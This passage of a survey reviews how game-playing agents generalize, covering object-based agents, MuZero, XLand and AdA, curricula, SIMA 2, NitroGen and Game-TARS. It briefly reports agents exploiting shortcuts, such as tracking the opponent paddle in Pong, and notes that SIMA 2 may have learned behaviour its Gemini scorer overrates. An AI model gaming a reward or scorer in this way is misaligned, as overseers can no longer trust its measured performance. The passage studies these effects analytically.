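SCoBots also did better when the game itself changed, losing less than 30 percent of their score in 9 of the 15 games. Still, most gameplay changes caused large drops in score for all the object-based agents. Some of these agents trained for 40 million frames and the image-based agent for 200 million, so part of the comparison is uneven.

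The agents cope with changed colours in these tests partly because their object lists come from a tool that reads the console's memory, where recolouring a ball does not change its position. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a less reliable detector by hiding 5 percent of objects and adding errors of about three pixels to positions. Agents that used neural networks instead of trees learned about as well under these conditions as with the original lists in every game except Kangaroo. But replacing the tool at test time with real detectors that learn to find objects without labels has lowered scores.

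Giving an agent a list of objects instead of an image isn't enough to prevent shortcuts, because a shortcut can also rely on objects. In Pong, the list leaves out thousands of irrelevant pixels but still includes the heights of both the ball and the opponent's paddle, and training gives the agent little reason to rely on the ball rather than the paddle. The same problem arises in CoinRun, where an agent can learn to head for the right-hand wall instead of the coin.

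The ready-made relations may even make the shortcut easier to learn. SCoBots calculate the vertical distance between every pair of objects, including the two paddles, so a decision tree can represent the shortcut with a single test of that distance.

Besides deleting the opponent from the list in Pong, the researchers added rewards in two other games. In Kangaroo, a bonus for approaching the joey led the agent to finish the level instead of staying to punch monkeys. In Skiing, bonuses for speed and for approaching the flags raised SCoBots' scores to human level, while agents without them did worse than random play. These corrections are simple to make when the agent is readable, but someone has to know what the right behaviour is. The designers also chose which object properties and relations the agent uses, and these leave out things like the layout of Ms. Pac-Man's maze.

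### MuZero on Procgen

A world model might help where object lists do not, because an agent that can predict the results of its actions can compare those results before it moves. Anand, Walker and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) with MuZero, a DeepMind agent that searches possible moves as AlphaZero does in board games, but uses a model it learns itself.

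MuZero's model turns the current screen into a list of numbers and learns to update the list for each possible action. From this list it predicts the rewards, values and good moves of the next few steps, but not the future screens. This could improve generalization because learning to predict may give the network better features, searching the model may reveal good moves in an unfamiliar level, and the search results can serve as training targets.

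Anand and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of each Procgen game, at the hard setting, for 30 million frames. To separate the possible benefits of learning a model from those of planning, they also trained a Q-learning agent that kept as much of MuZero's design as possible but had no model, and another agent that learned a model but did not plan. Scores are on Procgen's normalized scale, averaged over all 16 games.

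| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also reconstructs the screen | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also learns to recognize which screens come next | 0.63 |
| MuZero that also predicts its own future internal states | 0.64 |

Learning a model added 0.09, and using it to plan added another 0.05. The extra prediction tasks in the last three rows added more than planning did. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the network learned in order to predict. Without the extra tasks, MuZero's internal state in the game Chaser kept the character's exact current position but lost it when predicting five steps ahead, because predicting rewards alone did not require tracking it.

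The extra prediction tasks barely helped with 10 training levels but helped substantially with 100 or more. Among agents with equal scores on the training levels, those with the extra tasks usually did better on new levels, so the tasks also improved generalization itself. Unlike the Schema Network, MuZero received only the image, and Anand and colleagues did not tune it for individual games. However, the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the agents faced only the mildest kind of change.

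Transfer to new tasks was much weaker. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, MuZero trained on ten tasks and succeeded in 97.6 percent of attempts at them, but in only 26.5 percent of attempts at new tasks. Q-learning succeeded in 6.8 percent of attempts at the new tasks. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 17.7 percent of attempts at new ones and Q-learning in 10.8 percent. Reconstructing the screen, which had helped in Procgen, made almost no difference.

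Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for MuZero's difficulty with the new tasks. MuZero collected its data while pursuing the training tasks, so its model may be poor elsewhere, and its features may be biased towards whatever earned rewards in those tasks. Its memory covered only 15 frames. Above all, an agent can know how the arm moves without knowing what the new task requires. After ten million steps of fine-tuning on the new tasks, MuZero reached 94.1 percent in the ten-task version and 76.7 percent in the other.

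### Newer world models under changed conditions

Some newer designs combine objects with a world model. They divide an image into "slots", lists of numbers that should each come to represent one object, and predict how the slots will change. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers had mostly tested such models under the conditions they were trained in. One earlier model was tested on held-out Procgen levels, but its developers reported only how realistic the predicted images looked, not game scores.

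Nazirjonov and colleagues tested a slot-based model on two simulated robot tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and moving cubes. They compared it with two models that do not separate objects. The slot-based model and one of the other two used image features from a large vision network pretrained on other data. The third model learned everything from the robot data.

When objects in the block task changed appearance, the success rate stayed highest for the slot-based model, fell moderately for the model with pretrained features, and collapsed for the third model. Much of the robustness therefore came from the pretrained vision network rather than the slots. All three models failed when an object's shape changed, because a different shape moves differently when pushed. These tasks are not games, but the pattern resembles the Atari results, in which object-based agents handled new colours much better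 than new behaviour.

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tested DreamerV3 on unfamiliar games. DreamerV3 is a well-known agent that learns a world model and trains on imagined experience. The study used 20 of the public ARC-AGI-3 games and identified 69 "mechanics" in them, such as a tile that rotates any piece placed on it. Each model first trained on recordings of people playing other games. It then followed a recording of a new game, predicted each next screen, and could learn from the actual screen.

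Onoda and colleagues scored predictions only on the parts of the screen that a mechanic altered, because predicting no change at all gets 98.8 percent of the screen right. They counted a mechanic as learned once accuracy on those parts stayed at 80 percent or more until the end of the recording. DreamerV3 learned about one in ten mechanics, while their own model, WARC, learned about four in five. WARC learned half of all mechanics within about 80 occurrences each.

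WARC retrains all its weights after every move. With its weights frozen, it learned only about one mechanic in seven, so training on other games had given it few rules it could apply directly. That training still helped, because a version that started from random weights learned only about half the mechanics. DreamerV3 also kept training during the test, so updating the weights is not enough by itself. Onoda and colleagues scored the picture that DreamerV3 produced from its compressed internal state, and some of its errors may have arisen in that conversion.

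Better prediction helped with play. When WARC guided a simple exploring program, the program's official efficiency score on the public games rose from 0.15 to 0.46. WARC was given the recordings and the assumption that the four movement keys move things in four directions.

### Rules written directly into a network

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, November 2026) tried giving a network a game's rules without any training. Lehmann wrote 20 new games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and kept them unpublished. A language model received each game's source code with about half of the levels removed, and had to write the weights of a small network that would play the missing levels. The network had a fixed design with about 57,000 weights. The language model was not allowed to train the network or search for good weights, but it could revise its work up to three times after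 seeing how the network did on the levels provided.

The table compares the four strongest language models with ordinary training of the same network. The imitation learner copied a program that always finds a shortest solution.

| Player | Held-out levels solved |
|---|---|
| Python program written by a language model | 97–100% |
| Network designed and written by a language model | 68–90% |
| Fixed network, weights written by a language model | 33–56% |
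| Fixed network, trained by imitation | 11% |
| Fixed network, trained with PPO | 8% |
| Fixed network, trained by imitation on the held-out levels too | 90% |

The last row shows that the fixed network can play these levels, but ordinary training on the available levels did not produce weights that carried over. Lehmann points out that the comparison is very unequal, because the language models had the complete rules while the learners had only 15 to 30 starting positions per game. Agents that write a game's rules as code from their own play have a harder job, since they must first discover the rules.

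The contrast was even sharper when Lehmann redrew the games with different colours, shapes and orientations. The imitation learner fell from 92 to 13 percent on levels it had trained on, while the written weights lost between 1 and 8 percentage points. The difference comes from the first layers. Most of the written filters that read colour either treated at least eight colours alike or repeated the same pattern detector for several colours. In the trained networks, every filter responded differently to each of the 16 colours.

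The written networks are closer to programs than to trained networks. In the ones that language models designed themselves, 93 percent of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. The written networks are also extremely fragile. In a sample of 18 written versions of the fixed network, adding random noise one ten-millionth the size of the typical weight lowered success on held-out levels from 51 to 31 percent. Further training with PPO did not improve them, and their success rate had fallen to 4 percent by the first saved checkpoint.

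## XLand: training on a vast range of generated tasks

Designers can help an agent cope with change by building objects or rules into it, or by training an ordinary network on far more varied environments. If the environments vary enough, every shortcut fails in some of them, and the agent scores best by learning the task properly. On this view, agents overfit because their training is narrow, not because of the learning method.

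In earlier experiments, training on more levels closed the gap between training and test scores in Procgen, and random starts helped in Amidar, but the goal of each game never changed. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional world from DeepMind in which the goal changes too.

### Worlds, goals and other players

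An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player, and the other players. A program generates the world's floors and ramps and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs across them. Up to three players see the world in first person and can carry objects. Each has a gadget that can either freeze an object for five seconds or remove an object or player for three seconds.

Goals consist of simple relations, such as being near, on, holding or seeing something, and their opposites:

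goal = (relation AND relation AND …) OR (relation AND …) OR …

In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is "I see the opponent" and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". A player earns one point for every time step in which it meets its goal, and an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. About 200 relations can be combined into more than 10³⁷ different two-player games, though many differ only in details such as the colour of an object.

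The agent receives the image and its own goal as inputs, but not the other players' goals or its own reward. Because the goal differs from task to task, the agent can't rely on one fixed aim the way the CoinRun agent did when it always went right.

### Choosing tasks and comparing agents

Most of these tasks are too easy or too hard to be useful to any particular agent. Before training on a task, the system therefore runs ten test episodes with the agent and ten with a random policy. It accepts the task only if the agent rarely gets a high score, the agent reliably beats random play, and random play does badly. With one possible set of thresholds, it would reject a task if the agent ever scored above 450, if the agent failed even once to beat random play by 2 points, or if random play averaged 5 or more. The thresholds change during training.

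Without this filter, the agents' scores on their harder tasks fell by about 65 percent in one experiment, so varied tasks alone were not enough. The filter had the largest effect of the three components tested.

Stooke and colleagues also needed to compare agents across tasks with very different maximum scores. They divided each score by an estimate of the best achievable score, then ranked each agent's results from worst to best. An agent equals or beats its 10th-percentile score, for example, on about nine tasks in ten. They counted one agent as better than another only if it scored at least as high at every percentile from 0 to 50 and higher at one or more.

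Suppose a specialist scores 1 on 40 percent of tasks and 0 on the rest, while a generalist scores 0.3 on all of them. The specialist has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but it scores 0 at every percentile up to the 50th, so the generalist ranks higher.

### Results on new tasks

DeepMind trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The test set had 11,746 tasks, made from 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven co-players. The training generator excluded these worlds and games.

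| Measure on held-out tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The first two generations earned rewards for meeting a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged exploration. Some of the later improvement therefore comes from switching to the real reward. The remaining 5 percent of tasks were impossible even for people. Some required the agent to make an unwilling opponent hold an object.

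"Any reward" is a low standard, since one successful time step out of 900 is enough. The median of 112 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because the best achievable score is estimated from a fixed set of older agents. The figure therefore compares the new agent with those agents, not with people or perfect play.

The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent averaged 585 points on these, at least 65 percent of the best possible score. As a hider, it moved away from its opponent and often put a platform between them. As a seeker, it followed the hider closely.

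To measure progress at hide and seek, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the agent during the last generation's training and played every version against every other in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were generally better at both hiding and seeking, although none had trained on the game. Training did include the goal of seeing another player, but that player always had a goal other than hiding, so the game combined familiar parts in a new way.

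In another task, the agent had to place a purple cube near a yellow one and a black one while keeping those two apart. It first brought all three together, then rearranged them repeatedly, looking at the result each time. After about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement and stopped. The agent never observes its reward, so it had to recognize success from the image. An analysis of its network supports this, because the internal activity indicated with at least 80 percent accuracy whether the goal was currently met.

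A simple habit could produce this behaviour, even though it looks like deliberate trial and error. An agent that moves objects whenever its goal is unmet, and leaves them alone once it is met, will eventually solve many such puzzles. Stooke and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that the agent may fall back on experimenting when it has no immediate solution.

### Learning from repeated attempts

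DeepMind's next version of XLand added rules that the agent may have to discover, which makes some tasks impossible to solve reliably on the first attempt. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent may know only that a rule exists, not what triggers it.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA on these tasks. AdA gets several attempts at each task, and each attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world resets after each attempt, but AdA keeps its memory. Exploring in early attempts and using the findings in later ones earns more reward over the whole series, so training favours that strategy. At test time, AdA's weights are fixed and only its memory changes.

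In one held-out task, AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found the right one, then repeated the solution more quickly. According to Ghosh and colleagues' theory, an agent that does not know which game it is in should use this kind of policy. By the eighth attempt, AdA's score was close to that of an agent fine-tuned on the test tasks. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80 percent of 1,000 held-out tasks.

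Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks. Both improved with repeated attempts, and AdA improved at least as quickly as people on most tasks. This comparison is fairer than the one on simplified Atari games, where only the people could learn during the test. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA had also already trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play, so the study shows that it can adapt quickly in a world it knows very well.

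AdA solved a few tasks that people could not, which probably required precise control. People solved others that required using one object as a tool to move another, which AdA could not do. Situations that call for such tool use are extremely rare in XLand.

The same study provides some of the most direct evidence that variety matters. Bauer and colleagues trained agents on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. Agents trained on the larger pool did better on held-out tasks, especially when they used the larger of two networks, which suggests that big networks can overfit even 200 million tasks. That number somewhat overstates the variety in the smaller pool, which combined just 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. The researchers ran each of these experiments only once because they had seen little variation between runs.

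Larger networks did better too, with the greatest gains on harder tasks and after several attempts. But the largest network first had to learn by imitating a smaller agent. When it trained from scratch, it did worse than a network less than a tenth of its size.

### Regret and automatic curricula

XLand's task filter is an automatic curriculum, a program that chooses what an agent practises based on how well the agent is doing. Many such programs more often select levels with high regret, where the agent's average score is far below the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this approach to prevent goal misgeneralization.

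Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, use mazes with a key and a locked door to show why this is both useful and difficult. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the key and walk to the goal, but in a few, the door blocks the only route. The table gives invented figures for an agent that scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

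| Maze | Best possible | Agent's average | Regret | Highest so far minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open route | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Long, winding route | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Locked door, never solved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that chose the mazes with the lowest scores would waste half its time on the maze with the walled-off goal, while one that chose by regret would correctly prioritize the maze with the locked door. If the program always finds the level with the most regret and the agent minimizes that regret, then under certain conditions on the rewards, they can only settle where the agent solves every solvable level.

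Some programs estimate the best possible score from the agent's highest score so far. As the last column shows in simplified form, this estimate gives the locked door and the walled-off goal the same value, so the program misses the maze the agent could learn the most from. Another measure, learnability, is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, but it is also zero for both of these mazes.

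Mead and colleagues propose an estimate based on the agent's own predictions. It is high when the agent predicts that it will do well from a position it has reached, then does badly. They also generate each maze piece by piece as the agent explores, which gives the generator more immediate feedback. They report better results than earlier methods, particularly in large mazes. But to avoid impossible levels, they set the estimate to zero for any level the agent has never solved, so the agent must still get through a locked door once by some other means.

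In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) arrange levels from easier to harder, for instance by adding obstacles one at a time, and let the agent advance once it has mastered a level. The program later returns to areas where estimated regret is high. Someone has to specify what makes a level harder, which is easy in a maze but may not be in other games.

For AdA, a regret-based curriculum worked better than a filter like the original XLand's, and both worked far better than choosing tasks at random. But the advantage does not appear everywhere.

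### Physics puzzles and games written by a language model

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found in preliminary experiments that two regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels. Its environment generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters and must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. This rule covers tasks as different as walking, grasping and pinball.

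Matthews and colleagues instead chose random levels by learnability and trained agents on them with PPO for 5 billion steps. They then tested the agents on levels from a hand-designed set of 74. Agents trained and tested on small levels solved most of them without further training. Agents solved some of the medium levels, and their progress on large ones was slow and uneven. One likely reason is that more of the large random levels are impossible, so less of the agents' experience is useful.

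This is good evidence that an agent can learn general skills from random puzzles. But the agent receives a list of shapes with their positions and speeds, so it doesn't have to interpret an image, and the random generator could in principle have produced any of the hand-made levels. When fine-tuned, the general agent learned difficult levels much faster than a new agent, including some that the new agent never learned. The code and trained models are public, so other researchers can check these results.

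XLand and Kinetix each took a team of specialists to build. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write whole games from short descriptions, then converts them into training environments. Its versions of 24 Atari and Procgen games run at about a million steps per second on one machine during training. A further prompt can produce a variant, such as Breakout with three balls or Frostbite set in a jungle.

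Twenty people each played eight of the games for 100 seconds per game. Agents trained with PPO or IMPALA reached the human average in six of them, though in CoinRun only IMPALA did, after 81 million steps. Neither reached it in CaveFlyer or VVVVVV, a platform game in which the player reverses gravity.

These results provide little evidence about unfamiliar games, because each agent played only the game it had trained on. PlayTrain's held-out tests, like Procgen's, use new random seeds for the same game. Truong and colleagues also trained separate agents on the variants, so it is unknown whether an agent that had mastered ordinary Breakout could handle three balls. PlayTrain greatly reduces the resources needed to run that experiment.

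### What held-out tasks share with training

Every XLand task has the same controls, camera view, gadgets and basic physics, and every goal uses the same small set of relations. AdA's hidden rules change how the world works, but they all have the same form, in which a condition makes some objects disappear and others appear. The held-out tests therefore show that agents can recombine familiar elements in a huge number of ways, but not that they could play Atari or even another three-dimensional game with different controls.

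The XLand agent's failures show the limits of its training. In some hand-made tasks, it had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object, but it fell in and could not get out. The training generator never produced inescapable places, so the agent had never had a reason to avoid them. It also failed when it had to build several ramps or lead another player to a particular floor. These failures resemble those of Justesen and colleagues' Frogs agents on levels that those agents' training generator could not produce, although the XLand generator is far more varied.

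Fine-tuning corrected some of these failures quickly. On a selection of the hand-made tasks, the agent initially earned 39 percent of the maximum 900 points. After 100 million more steps on each task, about 30 minutes of training, it earned 77 percent. New agents given the same training earned 9 percent and usually scored nothing. The original agent also learned to lead the other player to the right floor. Its varied training had evidently given it skills that helped it learn tasks it could not solve immediately.

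The evidence supports the view that narrow training causes much of the overfitting seen in simpler games. It does not show that enough variety would remove overfitting altogether, since each generator leaves something out. Other groups would also find it hard to test the idea at this scale, because AdA's largest version had 533 million weights and repeating its training would be expensive even with all the code.

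A stricter test would change the game engine, the software that determines a game's physics and graphics. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) reports that an agent trained on about 150 hours of scripted play in generated Minecraft and Roblox games transferred its skills zero-shot to two other engines. However, the agent learned by imitation and started from a pretrained language model, so the result does not isolate the effect of generated games. *Play to Generalize* (2025) used reinforcement learning on Snake and a rotation puzzle and reports good results on unseen Atari games, but its agent was also a pretrained model.

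## Agents trained on many games and tested on unseen ones

Every XLand task has the same controls and physics, but a new video game brings new controls, artwork, menus and rules all at once. Since 2022, several groups have trained single networks on many existing games, hoping the networks would also learn to handle new ones.

The early networks played many games but relied on further training for new ones. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used one set of weights to play Atari games, control robots and hold conversations. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, from the same year, learned 41 Atari games. Its developers then fine-tuned it on five held-out games, according to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

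### Learning from recordings

These networks learn to play in much the same way as a language model learns to write. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and a game-playing network predicts the next action in a recording of someone's play. If o stands for what is on the screen and a for an action, training minimizes

loss = −Σ log P(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

Most of the agents in this section learned mainly by imitation, with little or no reinforcement learning. The imitation loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the recorded player's next action, and it does not include a reward. This method suits commercial games, which rarely let a program read the score or run the game at high speed.

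A Decision Transformer adds one more input, the return that the player went on to earn. The network learns which actions tend to come before high scores and which before low ones, and at test time users set this input to a high score. Luo and colleagues point out that this only selects among the kinds of play in the recordings and cannot add exploration that the recorded players never did.

Imitation also has a shortcut of its own. A player who walks forward holds down the same key for many frames, and in the recordings used by ByteDance Seed (2025), in *Game-TARS*, more than 90 percent of actions simply repeated the previous one. A network can therefore predict most actions correctly by copying the last one. To discourage this, the developers gave repeated actions less weight in the loss:

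weight = (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹

Here k counts how many steps in a row the action has stayed the same, so a new action has a weight of 1, its first repeat 1/2 and its second 1/4. The network's accuracy over all actions fell from 59 to 47 percent, but its accuracy on actions that were not repeats rose from 12 to 39 percent. Its success rate in Minecraft combat tasks also rose, from 14.5 to 22.2 percent.

Most gameplay videos online do not record which buttons the player pressed. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 71,000 hours of video in which the player displayed a picture of a gamepad with the pressed buttons lit up. A program read the buttons correctly in 96 percent of frames. Removing stretches with little input left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The researchers hid the gamepad picture during training so that the network could not read the pressed buttons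 from the screen.

### What "unseen" can mean

Luo and colleagues distinguish between holding out a map, a mode with changed goals or rules, and a whole game. An unseen game is not always a harder test than an unseen mode, because two games can share most of their controls and objectives. An agent may do well in an unseen game because it recognizes familiar objects despite new artwork, or because the usual keys still work, without having to reason about new rules.

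An agent may also have been trained on data from a supposedly unseen game at another stage. DeepMind's SIMA (2024) follows short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in three-dimensional games. Its developers kept some games out of the recordings it learned to imitate. But according to Luo and colleagues, the developers had already tuned SIMA's visual encoders, the parts that turn the screen into numbers, on images from some of those games. They left Goat Simulator 3 out of both, so it is a better test of how SIMA handles an unseen game than the games used in the tuning.

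Agents built on language models raise a similar problem, because they may have trained on online guides to popular games. SpireBench, a benchmark that Luo and colleagues describe, tests for such prior knowledge of the card game Slay the Spire by consistently renaming all its terms. Part of the models' skill came from what they already knew about the game. The strongest models matched an average human player but fell behind experts as a run went on.

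*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) also reports strong results on unseen games, but for a different task, in which a model infers from video which keys the player pressed. The model can use frames from after the action as well as before it. Inferring what someone did is much easier than deciding what to do, so these results provide little evidence about how well agents play unseen games.

### SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft

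SIMA's successor, SIMA 2, has had one of the more careful tests on whole games. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) built the agent in *SIMA 2* from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model that also handles images. They chose a small model because the agent has to respond quickly. They fine-tuned it mainly on recordings of people playing, including some in which one person followed another's instructions. A larger Gemini model added examples of reasoning and conversation to a small number of recordings.

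Reinforcement learning was the last stage of training and took place only in the training games. The agent practised tasks that a program could check, such as collecting a resource. It saw the same screen as a human player and acted through the keyboard and mouse. Training covered three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3, which had been the unseen test for the first SIMA.

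SIMA 2 needed its game training. Without it, the underlying model, Flash-Lite, completed 3.2 percent of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 percent. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first SIMA agent's success rate in these environments and came close to that of experienced players. But it scored about 15 percent lower than the original Flash-Lite on a mathematics test and about 20 percent lower on a science test.

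The SIMA Team measured success in two held-out games. One was ASKA, which is about building a Viking village. The other was Minecraft, where the team used 50 tasks from the MineDojo set.

| | ASKA | MineDojo |
|---|---|---|
| First SIMA | Only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map | Completed 2 of the 50 tasks |
| SIMA 2 | More than 10% above the first SIMA | More than 10% above the first SIMA; completed 26 of the 50 tasks |
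| New human players | 32% success on 25 tasks | 19% success on 16 tasks |

The lead of "over 10%" must mean percentage points, because the first agent succeeded at so few tasks in Minecraft that a relative gain of 10 percent would hardly be noticeable. The agent tried each MineDojo task in 15 worlds, and a task counts as completed in the table if the agent succeeded in any of them.

The human players had played other games and received written instructions on the controls. The SIMA Team counted only their first attempts, because people learned how the game worked within two or three tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a newcomer, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People often failed by running out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly.

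Counting first attempts is a sensible way to measure zero-shot play, but it leaves out people's main strength, which is learning as they play. In the study of simplified Atari games, people could learn during the test but the agents could not. Counting first attempts removes most of that advantage, and the gap between agents and people looks much smaller here.

ASKA is a better test than Minecraft because it came out in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably included little about it, whereas the internet has an enormous amount of material about Minecraft. But ASKA is also quite similar to games that SIMA 2 trained on, such as Valheim, another Viking survival game in which the player gathers wood, makes tools and constructs buildings. The result is good evidence that these skills carry over to new artwork and menus, but weaker evidence that the agent can learn unfamiliar rules.

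A third held-out game, The Gunk, is less like the training games. The player cleans up a planet with a suction device. SIMA 2 inferred from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it had to hold down the mouse button. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, but a person told it what to do at each stage. The SIMA Team did not measure a success rate.

### Practice without human recordings

The SIMA Team also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA. One Gemini model generated tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its scored attempts.

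The agent initially succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in ASKA. After several rounds of practice, it succeeded at all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played the game for hours. The same Gemini scorer supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from behaviour that the scorer overrates. In a second test, which depended less on the scorer, a person directed the agent through the early stages of the game. The version that had practised built a shelter within an hour, and the original version did not get nearly as far.

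By then ASKA was no longer an unseen game. The SIMA Team ran a similar experiment with separate training and test worlds in Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes from a description or an image. SIMA 2 had trained only on games and research environments, but it could already navigate to named objects in these photorealistic scenes. It then practised in city scenes, for example by looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of those tasks, often by 25 points or more, and also on most of the test tasks, which took place in natural landscapes.

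Genie 3 could in principle provide much more variety than XLand because it does not build its worlds from a fixed list of parts. So far, though, the tasks have mostly involved finding things, with a Gemini model scoring the results.

### What NitroGen's 52 percent compares

NitroGen, the network that Magne and colleagues trained on their 40,000 hours of video, learned entirely by imitation. It takes a single frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions. It has no memory of earlier frames and cannot follow instructions. Without fine-tuning, it completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten commercial games, and did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed ones. But for this test it had been trained on the whole video collection, which probably included the same games.

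To test the network on unseen games, the researchers trained it again without one game, then fine-tuned it on recordings of that game. They compared it with a network of the same design that started from random weights and trained on the same recordings with the same amount of computation. They did this for two games: a roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels) viewed from above at an angle, and a three-dimensional action role-playing game.

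| Held-out game | What the figure covers | Relative gain from earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | Average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| Action role-playing game | Average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| Action role-playing game | Combat tasks, 30 hours of data | 52% |
| Action role-playing game | Navigation tasks, 30 hours of data | 25% |
| Action role-playing game | Tasks specific to the game, 30 hours of data | 5% |

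NitroGen's headline improvement of "up to 52%" on unseen games therefore refers to one type of task in one game, after fine-tuning. The figure is also relative. If the new network completed 40 percent of the combat tasks, for example, the pretrained one would complete about 61 percent.

Earlier training helped with fighting and moving around, which work in similar ways in many games, but hardly helped with mechanics unique to one game. The researchers also think the role-playing game benefited more because such games were common in the videos, where action role-playing games made up 35 percent of all the hours.

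Luo and colleagues describe a controlled study that found much the same pattern across 120 combinations of data volume, variety of games and network size. More variety improved play in related worlds but did little in very different ones. Early in training, the networks learned to use the controls, which helped in every world. What they learned later helped only in the training worlds and similar ones.

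### Game-TARS and the best of five attempts

ByteDance Seed tested Game-TARS, a vision-language model, on unseen games without fine-tuning. The model had trained on more than 20,000 hours of play from over 500 games, together with ordinary text and images. In some recordings, the developers randomly reassigned keys and listed the changes in the model's instructions. For example, X might move a character forward instead of the usual W. They did this so that the model had to use the instructions to predict the right key, rather than rely on the usual controls.

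The unseen games were four short ones from the website Poki: a car race, a jumping game, an endless run and a flying game. The model received the basic rules and controls. It did better than new human players in the jumping and flying games and was close to them in the other two.

These scores are the best of five attempts. An agent that clears a level 30 percent of the time will clear it at least once in five attempts 83 percent of the time, so a best score can make an unreliable agent look reliable. The human figures were also best scores, from at least four people who had never played the games, so the comparison is not obviously unfair, but it compares good runs rather than typical ones. The games also paused while the model was computing, which removed much of the need for quick reactions, which are most of what these games demand.

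In the shooting game Doom, a small version of Game-TARS earned a higher average reward than GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all of four maps. Its training had included other shooting games, so it already had practice in aiming and dodging. It averaged 13.2 in Doom without reasoning in words, and 7.2 when it reasoned at every step. But in the number puzzle 2048, reasoning at every step more than doubled its score.

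A further experiment suggests that training on other games helped the agent in Minecraft, a familiar game. Adding a large amount of data from other games raised its Minecraft success rate from 42 to 65 percent. The total amount of training data also grew, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the variety of games.

### Tests on hundreds or thousands of games

Two or four held-out games are a small sample, and an agent's developers can choose games that suit it. *PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) used 5,734 games by independent developers, most obscure enough that models are unlikely to have seen a walkthrough. The paper tested 14 open models with 2 to 30 billion weights, none of which had trained on the benchmark's games. Each model received the game's title, genre and any instructions from its developer, and the game paused while the model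 chose an action.

The games have no common score, so another model rated progress from the videos on a scale of 0 to 4. A rating of 1 means the player was visibly in control, 2 that it scored points or reached a new area, and 4 that it finished the game. On 60 videos, the model's rating was within one level of a human rater's 90 percent of the time, while two human raters were within one level of each other 93 percent of the time. Agreement within one level is a loose standard on a five-level scale, but it is probably good enough for averages over thousands of games.

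Luo and colleagues report that, with no record of its earlier moves, the best open model averaged 0.84 on the games from itch.io, the larger of the benchmark's two sources. A model could get that average by scoring 2 on 42 percent of the games and 0 on the rest. The result does not show how well a specialized agent such as SIMA 2 would perform, and the benchmark excludes proprietary models.

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model wrote simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC game store Steam, and people tried them out and asked for corrections. Then 106 people each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. The models also had two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second to let them choose their next moves, so they took at least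 12 times as long as people.

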